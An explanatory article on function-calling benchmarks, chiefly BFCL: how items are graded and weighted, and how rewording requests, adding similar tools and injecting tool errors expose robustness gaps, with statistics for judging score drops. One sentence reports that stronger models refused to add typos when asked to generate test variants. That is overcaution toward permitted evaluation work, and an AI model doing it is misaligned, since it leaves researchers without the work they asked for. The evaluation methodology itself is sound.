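# Function-calling benchmarks: how leaderboard design can miss robustness failures

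## What a function-calling leaderboard measures

A function-calling benchmark tests how well a language model operates software tools. Language models produce text, so on their own they can't look up tomorrow's weather, move a file or book a flight. Developers give them descriptions of programs that can. The model writes the name of a program and the values to run it with in a fixed format, and ordinary software reads that output, runs the program and returns the result to the model. The structured output is called a function call, or tool call. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, work largely by making one call after another.

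Leaderboards rank models by how often they get function-calling tasks right, and developers quote the rankings when they release a model. A high rank shows that a model can produce the right calls for a particular set of test cases. It does not show whether the model would still do so if the user phrased the request differently, the list of tools were messier, or one of the tools stopped working.

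### A single call

The best-known ranking is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which its creators, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call the de facto standard. One of its test cases, which Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces, has all the basic parts. A user describes a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time, and wants to know the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. Along with the request, the model receives a description of one tool in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Somewhat shortened, it looks like this:

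```json
{
  "name": "calc_binomial_probability",
  "description": "Probability of k successes in n trials",
  "parameters": {
    "n": "integer",
    "k": "integer",
    "p": "float"
  },
  "required": ["n", "k", "p"]
}
```

The correct output is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model does no probability theory here. It has to see that the tool fits the question, find three numbers in a chatty paragraph, turn 60% into 0.6, and put each number under the right name. (Swapping n and k would give a well-formed call and a useless answer.)

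A toolkit is the set of tool descriptions that a model receives with a request, and in this case it contains one tool. Each benchmark item consists of a request, a toolkit and a reference answer.

BFCL's basic grader checks a call's structure by abstract syntax tree (AST) matching. A parser turns the model's output into a tree, which for a function call amounts to a tool name plus a list of arguments with their values, and the grader compares these with the correct ones on file. *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated walkthrough of the benchmark, gives the checks in order. The tool name must match, every required argument must be present, and no argument may appear that isn't in the tool's description. The types must match, though a whole number passes where the tool takes a decimal. Finally, the values must match, with some leniency about spaces and punctuation in text. Under these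 rules, `p=60` fails because its value is wrong, and an extra `sides=6` fails because the tool has no such argument.

AST matching never runs the tool. Patil and colleagues chose this approach because it is quick and reliable and scales to thousands of functions, which nobody then has to keep in working order. (The die item itself comes from an older split designed for running the call and comparing results. The current version has no such split.)

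### From single calls to web search

BFCL came out of Gorilla, a UC Berkeley project that trains models to use tools. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a post by members of the BFCL team, reports that the group trained its own function-calling model after finding no open one that worked reliably, and then needed a way to measure how well models performed the task. The leaderboard was public by 13 March 2024, when the software developer Willison (2024) linked to it. Gorilla's model was then the only non-proprietary one in the top ten.

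The first version covers single requests that the model should act on at once. Its four main categories have names that are easy to misread, and Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, explain them with examples:

- A *simple* item has one tool and needs one call, like the die question.
- A *multiple* item also needs only one call, but the toolkit holds two to four tools and the model has to pick. One such item puts a weather tool next to the probability tool.
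- A *parallel* item needs several independent calls, for instance to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15.
- A *parallel-multiple* item needs several calls to different tools, for instance to get the weather in Ottawa and the chance of five wins in ten attempts.

None of these items requires the model to use the result of one call in the next. The first version also has *irrelevance* items, where the model should make no call. EvalScope, a testing toolkit that runs on BFCL's software package, gives an example in *BFCL-v4* in which the user wants the area of a triangle but the only tool computes body mass index.

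Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for that package, lists three further versions. The second, from August 2024, added "live" items, meaning that users and companies contributed the tool descriptions and requests. *STAR* (2026), a paper on training very small function-calling models, says these items were added because models may already have seen the older public ones during training.

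The third version followed in September 2024 with multi-turn conversations inside simulated environments, such as a file system or a stock-trading account. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the four sets of 200 items, all variations on the same scenarios. The base and long-context sets give the model everything it needs. A third set removes a necessary tool for one turn, and a fourth removes a necessary value from what the user says. In the last two sets, the model should notice the gap and ask. But the user is a fixed script that supplies the missing piece on the next turn whatever the model has said, and it never answers a question.

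The fourth version of BFCL, which Gorilla announced in July 2025, moved towards agentic tasks. *AgenticQwen* (2026) describes its web-search items as requiring a model to issue queries, read snippets or whole pages, and put together an answer. Half of these items withhold the snippets. The memory items test whether a model can use stored information, across three kinds of store. This version also includes a format-sensitivity test, which does not count towards the total score.

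The table shows EvalScope's count of the scored items and each group's weight in the total. Another 16 items, where the model should make some relevant call, don't count towards the total.

| Group | What the items test | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | single requests by the benchmark's creators | 1,150 | 10% |
| Live | single requests from users | 1,351 | 10% |
| Hallucination | irrelevance: making no call when no tool fits | 1,124 | 10% |
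| Multi-turn | conversations in simulated environments | 800 | 30% |
| Agentic | web search (200) and memory (465) | 665 | 40% |

The weights come from the formula that EvalScope publishes, and *BFCL Practical Guide* quotes the same five numbers from BFCL's source code. A small sample run of the model qwen-plus on EvalScope's page provides a check. The group scores there are 0.3584 for agentic, 0.375 for multi-turn, 0.85 for live, 0.85 for non-live and 0.95 for hallucination, so the formula gives

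$$0.4(0.3584) + 0.3(0.375) + 0.1(0.85 + 0.85 + 0.95) = 0.5209,$$

which is the overall score the software printed.

These weights have little to do with the number of items. Single requests (the first three rows) make up 71% of all items, scored and unscored, but 30% of the total score. Individual items differ even more in weight, because the group scores are averages of averages. The sample run adds up only if the agentic score is the plain mean of a web-search score and a memory score, which makes each of the 200 web-search items worth 0.1 percentage points of the total. A simple Python item is worth about 0.002 points, because it is one of 400 in a category that shares a quarter of the non-live score with Java and JavaScript. One web-search item therefore affects the total about as much as 48 simple Python items. If a weakness in handling ordinary requests lowered a model's score by ten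 points on every non-live and live item group, its total would fall by two points.

A model that never calls a function passes every item in the hallucination group. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that a model specialised in formal mathematics averaged 5.35% on live and non-live calls but scored 95.83% on irrelevance. After further training on 100 examples of tool use, its calling accuracy rose to 78.37% and its irrelevance score fell to 21.67%. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) likewise reports near-perfect hallucination scores for models that struggle with simple calls. A good score in this group is therefore evidence of judgement only if the model also does well on items that require a call.

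### Programs and models as graders

AST matching works when the correct calls can be listed in advance. Over a long conversation, many different sequences of calls can often produce the same result, so BFCL switches to state grading, which compares the state of the simulated system with a reference state. If the task was to move a report into a temporary folder, the grader checks whether the report is there.

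Some tasks only read information and don't change the system, so BFCL needs a second check. Liu and Han explain that the model's calls so far must have returned every value that the reference calls returned. The model can take extra steps, and EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* gives the example of listing a directory several times. A turn ends when the model outputs no valid call, and a model that takes more than 20 steps in one turn fails.

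BFCL compares states after every turn, and an item passes only if every turn passes. Liu and Han point out that a model can fail an item by finishing work one turn earlier than scripted or by writing a value in a different notation. A model also fails if it makes no call on a turn where the reference has one, even if it used that turn to ask a sensible question. The grader skips turns where the reference has no call.

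A third kind of grader is a language model that reads the output and judges it. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, takes this approach to BFCL's basic multi-turn items. The judge is given the expected calls for each round and returns a 1 or a 0 with a short explanation. File paths and other values need only be equivalent in meaning, so a judge can accept an answer that a program would reject over notation. But judges cost money and may grade the same output differently on different days. *Notation Matters* (2026), which ran four benchmarks, rated BFCL the most reproducible of them because its AST matcher needs no judge. Reproducible grading can still be wrong. BFCL has some faulty reference answers, and a program that grades against one makes the same mistake every time.

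### Simulated customers and real services

BFCL's scripted user is its least realistic part, and tau-bench replaces the script with a second language model. The model under test plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and the simulated customer responds to what the agent does. The grader then compares the final database with a reference. Tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools.

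Other benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services, and have models work through the same interfaces that deployed agents use. Their tasks can be long, with models needing an average of 16.2 turns and 17.4 tool calls per task on MCPMark, according to *Function Calling and Agentic AI in 2025*, a blog post by the vendor Klavis AI.

### Robustness, and three design choices

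Robustness in function calling has two parts. The first is that a model behaves in the same valid way when a change to the input shouldn't alter the right action. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), a robust model produces an equivalent call when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a model can make the same wrong call every time. Some changes should also alter the call. If a request changes a die's chance of landing on six from 60% to 50%, a model that still uses `p=0.6` has failed.

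The second part is sensible recovery when tools fail, where the right action does change. If a search tool times out, the model might try again, use another tool or tell the user what went wrong, but it should not make up a result. Tool errors are common. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. Some presumably came from bad calls by the agents rather than from broken services, but an agent has to handle both.

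Leaderboards usually give each request one wording, use a clean toolkit, and sum up the result in a single number. These choices make robustness in this sense hard to see, though there are good practical reasons for all three.

BFCL uses one wording per item mainly to save money and time. It already has 5,106 items, and ten wordings of each would mean more than 50,000. The web-search items run on a paid search service, and the memory items need a slow preparatory run. A fixed text also ensures that two laboratories give their models the same test. But the choice of wording can affect scores. For *BFCL Audio*, Salesforce and Berkeley researchers rewrote BFCL requests as casual speech, turned them into synthetic audio and gave models the transcripts. Scores typically fell by 10 to 20% compared with the text version. *BFCL Audio* attributes the drop mostly to names and other details garbled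 in transcription, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of wording. It still suggests that the original written requests are close to the easy end of what users produce.

A clean toolkit has a few clearly different tools that work as described. The triangle question with its body-mass tool is typical, as is a choice between a weather tool and a probability tool. Such items are easy to grade because the right call is clear. If the author adds a second probability tool with a slightly different description, the item may have two defensible answers, and someone has to review the cases by hand. Simulated tools that never time out also make runs repeatable. Some parts of BFCL are less tidy. The live items contain whatever descriptions users submitted, one multi-turn set takes a tool away, and Gorilla lists error recovery among the features of the web-search test. Still, most single-request items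 pose an easier choice than an agent with dozens of overlapping tools would face.

Overall "BFCL V4" scores from different papers may not be comparable, because many researchers don't run the whole benchmark. Gorilla's package counts categories that a team has not run as zero, so skipping web search can lower a model's overall score by up to 20 points. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives no overall score, *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) averages the live, non-live and multi-turn groups equally, and *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports an "Overall" that covers live and non-live calls only. *Close the Loop* (2025) went back to the third version because every new item in the fourth scored zero. For web search, EvalScope warns that running without enough search credit can have this effect.

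A model's overall score can stay almost the same while its scores on individual categories change. *TOUMAII* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of good and bad tool calls for training, compares a small Granite model with versions trained on slices of the data. After training on the first slice, overall accuracy went from 37.76% to 37.58%. Accuracy on live items rose from 76.54% to 77.79%, but irrelevance detection, the ability to avoid calling an unsuitable tool, fell from 75.97% to 69.11%.

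## How to perturb a benchmark item and score the change

A perturbation is a controlled change to a benchmark item. An evaluator runs a model on the original item, changes one thing in the item, such as the wording of the request, and runs the model again. If the model does clearly worse across many items, the change probably caused the drop, because everything else stayed the same.

What the model should do after the change depends on what the evaluator changed. The die question, whose correct call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, can illustrate this:

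| Change to the item | Right response |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | the same call |
| Add a tool that looks up weather forecasts | the same call |
| Change the number of rolls from 20 to 30 | the same tool, with `n=30` |
| Delete the chance of a six | ask the user for it |
| Return a timeout instead of a result | try again, or report the problem |

Rewording the question or adding an irrelevant tool doesn't change the correct call, so the evaluator can keep the reference answer. Changes that alter the correct call need a new reference answer. For example, if an evaluator deletes a required value, such as 60%, from the question but keeps the old reference answer, a model that guesses 0.6 will pass and one that sensibly asks for the missing value will fail.

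### Behavioural tests and contrast sets

The idea comes from software engineering. Programmers often can't say what the right output of a complicated program is, but they may know how two outputs should relate. For example, adding a filter to a search should never produce more results. Engineers call such checks metamorphic tests.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought these checks to language processing with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the output. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change whether a program rates the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these cases. CheckList's directional tests make changes that should push the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. When the researchers added phrases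 like "You are lame" to tweets, Google's service rated 34.6% of the tweets as noticeably more positive.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out that these tests check the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct. They therefore work on unlabelled data but miss consistent mistakes. Function-calling benchmarks already have reference answers, so evaluators usually grade both versions against those.

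*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) mainly uses edits that change the right answer. One item pairs a photograph of two similar dogs with a sentence that describes it correctly. Replacing "dogs" with "cats", or "two" with "three", makes the sentence false, but a model that relies on a superficial cue will often keep its old answer. Experts wrote such variants for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original test sets.

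Gardner and colleagues warn that such tests can reveal a weakness but can't confirm that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible variant. A function-calling model that handles ten rewordings of a request might still fail on an eleventh.

### The procedure

Applied to a function-calling benchmark, the method has seven steps:

1. Choose items with sound reference answers.
2. Write one or more variants of each item, changing one thing at a time.
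3. Check that the meaning and all argument values survive, or write a new reference answer if the change should alter the call.
4. Remove any added tool that also fulfils the request.
5. Widen the accepted answers to cover whatever the variant makes reasonable.
6. Run the model on both versions with the same settings, and score them with the same grader.
7. Read a sample of the new failures.

Most of the work lies in making sure that a failed variant really is the model's fault.

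One safeguard when choosing items is to run the reference call. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) ran it for every candidate item and kept those whose call returned the expected result. This shows that the call works, but not that it is the only good one. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took items from five older benchmarks, including BFCL, and kept 199 with a valid and unique reference call. The source benchmark for *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) offered only a GPT-3.5 solution as a reference, so three experts selected the correct tools by hand.

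Researchers mostly use language models to write the variants. For *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, two IBM researchers had Llama 3.1 70B rephrase the requests in 200 BFCL items while preserving numbers and names. A request about a $200,000 property that depreciates by 3% a year became one about a $200,000 asset that loses 3 percent of its worth each year. Zhou and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini to add two to four typos to each request. They chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add them.

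Other changes need only a few lines of code. Huang and colleagues shuffled the order of the tools, and Zhou and colleagues intercepted the model's first call and returned a fixed error message instead of the result.

A language model told to preserve names and numbers may still change them. Zhou and colleagues had a second model rate 196 pairs of original and changed texts from 1 to 5 for equivalence. The average was at least 4.7 for all four types of change, and no pair scored 2 or below, the range for a shifted or broken intent. But in one pair, the typos turned the names of a patient and a doctor into "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", although the instructions ruled out changes to proper nouns. A model that copies "Jonh" into its function call then fails an exact match.

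In another pair, an argument's description had changed from "standard deviation" to "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a model that took the new description literally would supply the wrong number. A high average rating for meaning can hide faults like these. It seems safer to check that the changed item still determines the value of each argument in the reference call.

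The number of rewordings checked also matters. The IBM researchers read 50 of theirs and found no errors. Even if a random sample of 50 has no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence), or 11 or 12 faulty items out of 200. That many could lower the score by several points without any weakness in the model. A set of 200 items is small enough to read in full.

The IBM researchers also enlarged the toolkits by generating requests similar to the original, then generating tools to fulfil them. For example, an item about the most points in a single NBA game gained a tool for points over a whole career. The average toolkit grew from 2.7 to 5.6 tools.

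Occasionally a new tool did the same job as the original. In one pair, both tools translated a sentence between two given languages, but their names and argument names differed, and the grader would have accepted only one of them. To catch these cases, the researchers converted each tool's names and descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and dropped new tools whose similarity to the original exceeded 0.8. This filter is easy to run, but it compares descriptions rather than what the tools do, so it could keep an equivalent tool with an unusual description or drop a legitimate distractor with a very similar one. A more direct check is to consider, for each added tool, whether any choice of arguments would fulfil the request.

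**Widening the accepted answers.** A harmless rewording can make a new answer reasonable. One BFCL item is about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and its grader accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. When the request was reworded to use "Miami,FL", models answered "Miami, FL" and failed because that wasn't on the list, even though the much vaguer "FL" would have passed. An evaluator can add the missing values before scoring, or use a grader that compares meanings.

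Changes that alter the right response require more judgement to score. Zhou and colleagues inject an error and then give credit only for a correct retry. That is sensible for a timeout, but one of their error messages is for invalid or expired credentials. Repeating the call probably won't fix that, yet a model that tells the user about the problem scores zero. Zheng and colleagues have the model state whether a failed call is worth retrying, and they treat permission errors as usually not worth retrying. The same behaviour can therefore count as robust on one benchmark and as a failure on the other. A change can also remove so much information that the item becomes unsolvable.

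Zheng and colleagues had people check 140 results, ten from each of their 14 perturbation types, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Hiding the verdicts is a good precaution because someone who knows that an answer failed may go looking for a reason. The IBM researchers found the Miami problem by examining errors. Some items that the model passes only after the change are also worth reading, because the rewording may have given the answer away, for example by naming the tool.

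### Four measures of the change

The simplest measure is the drop, which is the clean score minus the score on perturbed items. It can be absolute, in percentage points, or relative to the clean score:

$$\text{absolute drop} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{pert}}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{pert}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For a model with a clean score close to 100%, the drop in percentage points is nearly the same as the relative drop, but for weaker models the two can differ widely. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had a clean score of 70.9%, and misleading information about the tools lowered it by 32.6 points, a relative drop of 46%. Their abstract gives average drops as percentages, but these are differences in percentage points. The IBM researchers report relative drops, so the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

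A small drop doesn't by itself make a model a good choice, so the drop should be reported with the clean score. When Zhou and colleagues injected tool errors, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell 17.4 points, from 51.8% to 34.4%. LoopTool-32B fell 39.6 points, from 77.9% to 38.3%, but still passed more of the perturbed items than Llama did.

All-variants accuracy is the share of items that a model passes in every version, including the original. The measure comes from work on contrast sets, where Gardner and colleagues call it contrast consistency. Suppose a benchmark has four versions of each item and a model passes 75% of all the versions. Its all-variants accuracy could be 75% if it passes every version of three quarters of the items and fails every version of the rest, or zero if it fails exactly one version of each item. All-variants accuracy tends to fall as evaluators add variants, so it is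 comparable only between tests with the same number of variants.

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes between the clean and the perturbed version. For a benchmark of N items, let L be the number of lost passes (passed clean, failed perturbed) and G the number of gained passes (failed clean, passed perturbed). Then

$$\text{absolute drop} = \frac{L - G}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{L + G}{N}.$$

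If a model fails 30 items it previously passed and passes 30 it previously failed, its pass rate does not drop, because the gains cancel the losses. The flip rate includes all 60 items, since it counts every result that changed in either direction.

An average can hide opposite changes on individual tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a model before and after further training, with repeated attempts at each task. The average pass rate on 98 retail tasks rose by 3.9 points. Individual pass rates rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and did not change on 37. Only 10 of the changes were statistically significant on their own.

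Some results would flip without any perturbation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Huang and colleagues ran Mixtral-8x7B three times on the same tasks, and it solved 20 tasks in the second and third runs that it had failed in the first.

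Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so they inflate the flip rate and lower all-variants accuracy but on average leave the drop unchanged. One way to measure them is to run the clean items twice and count the flips between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. Repeated runs also yield pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do.

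Another option is to set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test.

### An invented example with two models

Suppose an evaluator rewords 200 items and gets the following results. The models and numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
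|---|---|---|
| Passed clean | 190 (95%) | 186 (93%) |
| Passed perturbed | 170 (85%) | 182 (91%) |
| Passed both | 165 | 180 |
| Lost passes | 25 | 6 |
| Gained passes | 5 | 2 |
| Failed both | 5 | 12 |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 2 points |
| Relative drop | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| All-variants accuracy | 82.5% | 90% |
| Flip rate | 15% | 4% |

Model A leads Model B by two points on the clean items, so a leaderboard with only those items would rank A first. On the reworded items, B leads by six points. The wording spread, which is the range of the gap between two models across wordings, is therefore eight points (from +2 to −6).

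The clean ranking was weak evidence to begin with. If the 200 items are a random sample of the requests that the benchmark is meant to represent, another sample would give somewhat different scores. Miller gives the standard error of a pass rate s on n items as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For Model A this is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 200, or about 1.5 points. For Model B it is about 1.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is

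$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so A's true lead could be anywhere from −2.7 to +6.7 points.

### Testing whether a drop is real

The calculation above ignores that both models attempted the same items. Miller recommends comparing results item by item, because the same items tend to be hard for different models, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty from the noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied paired comparison to 40 model comparisons from a public leaderboard. The paired method typically needed less than half as many items as the unpaired one to detect the same gap.

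Clean and perturbed versions of an item form natural pairs, and the usual test for pass-or-fail results is McNemar's test. It uses only the items whose verdict flips. If the perturbation makes no difference on average, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test then comes down to whether the split between losses and gains could plausibly have come from a fair coin, as *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains it. When losses outnumber gains, the exact two-sided p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven, is

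$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{G}\binom{L+G}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L+G}.$$

Model A has 30 flips, of which 25 are losses. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.03% of the time, so A's drop is very unlikely to be chance. Model B has eight flips, of which six are losses. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time, so B's drop could easily be noise.

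There is also an approximate version, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare two measurements of the same model:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|L-G|-1)^2}{L+G}.$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so Model A's result (12.0) is significant and Model B's (1.1) is not. The exact test is safer when there are few flips, and the choice of test can matter in borderline cases even on a large benchmark. Kotawala describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 items, where an approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

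Because the result depends on the number of flips, a larger drop can be less significant than a smaller one. Huang and colleagues used a paired t-test, which works in a similar way, on 200 tasks with a DeepSeek model. Shuffling the toolkit lowered the model's success rate by 7.5 points, and adding related but useless tools lowered it by 7 points. Only the 7-point drop was significant, probably because shuffling caused more flips in both directions.

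It would be a mistake to conclude that A is more fragile than B simply because A's drop is significant and B's isn't. The evaluator has to test the difference between the drops. The standard error of a drop is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(L+G) - \frac{(L-G)^2}{N}},$$

which gives 2.6 points for A and 1.4 for B. A's drop is eight points larger than B's. If the two drops are independent, that difference has a standard error of 3.0 points and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. (They may not be quite independent, since one badly worded variant can trip up both models. With the full results, the evaluator could compute the difference for each item instead.) So there is decent evidence that rewording hurts A more.

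Comparing the two models on a given version is a separate test, and its result depends on which items each model fails. A's lead on the clean items is not significant, whichever items the models failed. Even in the most favourable case for A, where its ten failures are all among B's 14, the models would disagree on only four items, all in A's favour, and p would be 0.125.

On the perturbed items, A fails 30 and B fails 18. The p-value for this difference is about 0.0005 if all of B's failures are among A's, and about 0.11 if the models have no failures in common. We can't tell from the totals in the table whether B's lead on these items is real, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish results for every item.

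### How many items, and how many variants

Model B's drop of two points isn't significant, but that doesn't show that rewording has no effect on B. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about −1 to +5 points, so the test may just have been too small. Kotawala gives the number of pairs that a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level:

$$N^{*} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2},$$

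where σ_D² is the variance of the differences within pairs. For Model B this variance is about 0.04, so detecting a two-point drop would take nearly 800 items. Small gaps can be hard to establish even with far more data. On MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten fell short of this standard.

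Four variants of each of 200 items give a less precise estimate than 800 independent items, because variants of one item share its difficulty and quirks. Miller gives a similar example from MGSM, a benchmark with 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. The standard error is 0.86 points if the 2,500 versions are treated as independent, but 1.62 if they are grouped by question. For paraphrases, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their variants.

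Zhou and colleagues' 3,522 perturbed items all come from the same 199 originals. They report perturbed accuracy to within about ±1.6 points, which would be right for 3,522 independent items. Because many items share an original, the true uncertainty is probably larger. Their intervals for the drops in accuracy, however, may be too wide. For rewordings and typos, the intervals are around ±7 points, close to what an unpaired calculation gives, and comparing each variant with its own original would probably narrow them.

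## Rewording requests and adding similar tools on BFCL

Early robustness tests of tool use mostly changed the tools, not the user's request. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) took 105 requests and corrupted the names of tools and arguments. The mild version inserted, dropped or replaced up to a third of the characters in a name. The medium version reversed names or replaced them with random strings. The heavy version shuffled names among the tools or added a new required argument. Each tool kept its description, so a careful reader could still work out which one to use.

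Three university students picked the right tool for an average of 88.6% of the clean items and 85.7% of the items that mixed several kinds of noise, while GPT-4 fell from 80% to 58.1%. GPT-4 did worse with slightly misspelt names (77.1%) than with reversed or random ones (84.3%). When a tool was called `predOict_aTge`, GPT-4 tended to correct the spelling and call `predict_age`, which didn't exist. Such corrections caused 29% of its tool-selection errors at the mild level. Strict matching is fair here because a real system would also have rejected the call.

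Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) varied the number of unneeded tools in *ToolSandbox*, an Apple benchmark of phone-assistant tasks. Going from no extra tools to the full set of 34 lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 67.2 to 58.8 out of 100, but GPT-4o's only from 75.1 to 72.6. Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher with ten extra tools (70.0) than with none (68.3).

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor of IBM, argues that such tests reveal little about deployed agents. Developers choose their tools' names, so they can avoid ones like `predOict_aTge`. They can't control how users phrase requests, and they have only partial control over which tools end up together in a toolkit. The study therefore varied both on BFCL.

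### Two changes to the same 200 items

Each of the study's 200 single-turn items has one version with a reworded request and another with a larger toolkit. No version has both changes, so the results don't show whether their effects compound.

Llama 3.1 70B reworded the requests. Its prompt gave one example, a question about a triangle with sides of 5, 4 and 3 units, reworded with a different word order but the same three numbers.

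The larger toolkits imitate a common agent design. An agent may have access to far more tools than its developers want to list in every prompt. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor mention one for fixing GitHub issues that has about 1,200 tools. Developers usually add a search step that shortlists the tools most relevant to the request, and the model sees only those. Many of the shortlisted tools are similar to each other, whereas the tools in an original BFCL item are mostly unrelated.

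To create such neighbours, the researchers first had Llama write new requests that were close to the original but needed a different function. The prompt warned against changes that only affect the arguments. For example, changing a request for a double room at a Marriott to one for a single room at a Hilton is unsuitable, because one booking function can handle both. A better variation changes a request for the matches on a particular date to one for college-league matches over a whole winter season.

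Another model, Code Llama 13B, then wrote a tool description for each new request, following the naming style and level of detail of the original tools. The researchers found the new descriptions indistinguishable in style from the originals. After the similarity filter removed duplicates, each item had about three extra tools on average. The model being tested still received the original request, so the reference answer stayed the same.

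The nine models were strong performers on BFCL as of January 2025, and AST matching graded their calls. These are the scores for eight of them:

| Model | Original | Reworded | More tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
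| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 88.5% |

The ninth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is missing here because its published results contradict each other. Its three scores are identical to GPT-4o-mini's, but the paper reports relative drops of 11% and 2% for Haiku and 17% and 6% for GPT-4o-mini. The scores work out to drops of 17% and 6%, so they fit GPT-4o-mini. Someone probably copied them into Haiku's row by mistake, in which case Haiku's performance dropped less than the listed scores suggest.

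For the other eight, rewording lowered scores by 13.7 points on average and extra tools lowered them by 3.5. Zhou and colleagues later summarised the study as showing 13–19% degradation from rephrasing and toolkit changes. That range is right for rewording without the two Claude models, but much too high for the added tools, which lowered no model's score by more than 8%.

### The "Miami, FL" problem

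Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures on reworded requests to the grader rather than the models. When they sorted the errors, they found that 70–90% came from argument values that didn't match the accepted ones. These numbers may therefore exaggerate how much more of a problem rewording is than extra tools.

Their example is the humidity item from the previous section, where the grader accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" but not "Miami, FL". A model that copies the place from the request passes with the original wording ("Miami,Florida") and fails with the rewording ("Miami,FL"). BFCL's leniency about spaces and punctuation doesn't help, because the letters differ. Both times the model picks the right tool, `weather.humidity_forecast`, and the right city.

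Many of the rewordings changed the written form of a name, and the lists of accepted values didn't include the new forms. The researchers checked 50 rewordings for changes of meaning, but that check couldn't catch this problem, since "Miami,FL" and "Miami,Florida" are the same place. An evaluator also has to check whether the natural answer to the reworded request is on the list.

Rewording an item therefore changes the text the model gets and also makes the answer list, written for the original text, fit less well. The score falls even if the model handles both texts equally well. Differences between models are also hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only seven points, half as many as most of the others. It may be better at handling new phrasings, or it may just tend to write state names in full.

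A better list could eliminate nearly all of the drop or none of it, depending on how many failures were harmless differences in notation. Llama 3.1 70B failed seven of the 200 original items and 35 of the reworded ones. If 70–90% of those 35 failures were value mismatches, that makes about 25 to 31. If all of these mismatches were harmless, the model's score on reworded requests would rise from 82.5% to between 95% and 98%, about the same as its original score. If none were harmless, the drop would remain 14 points.

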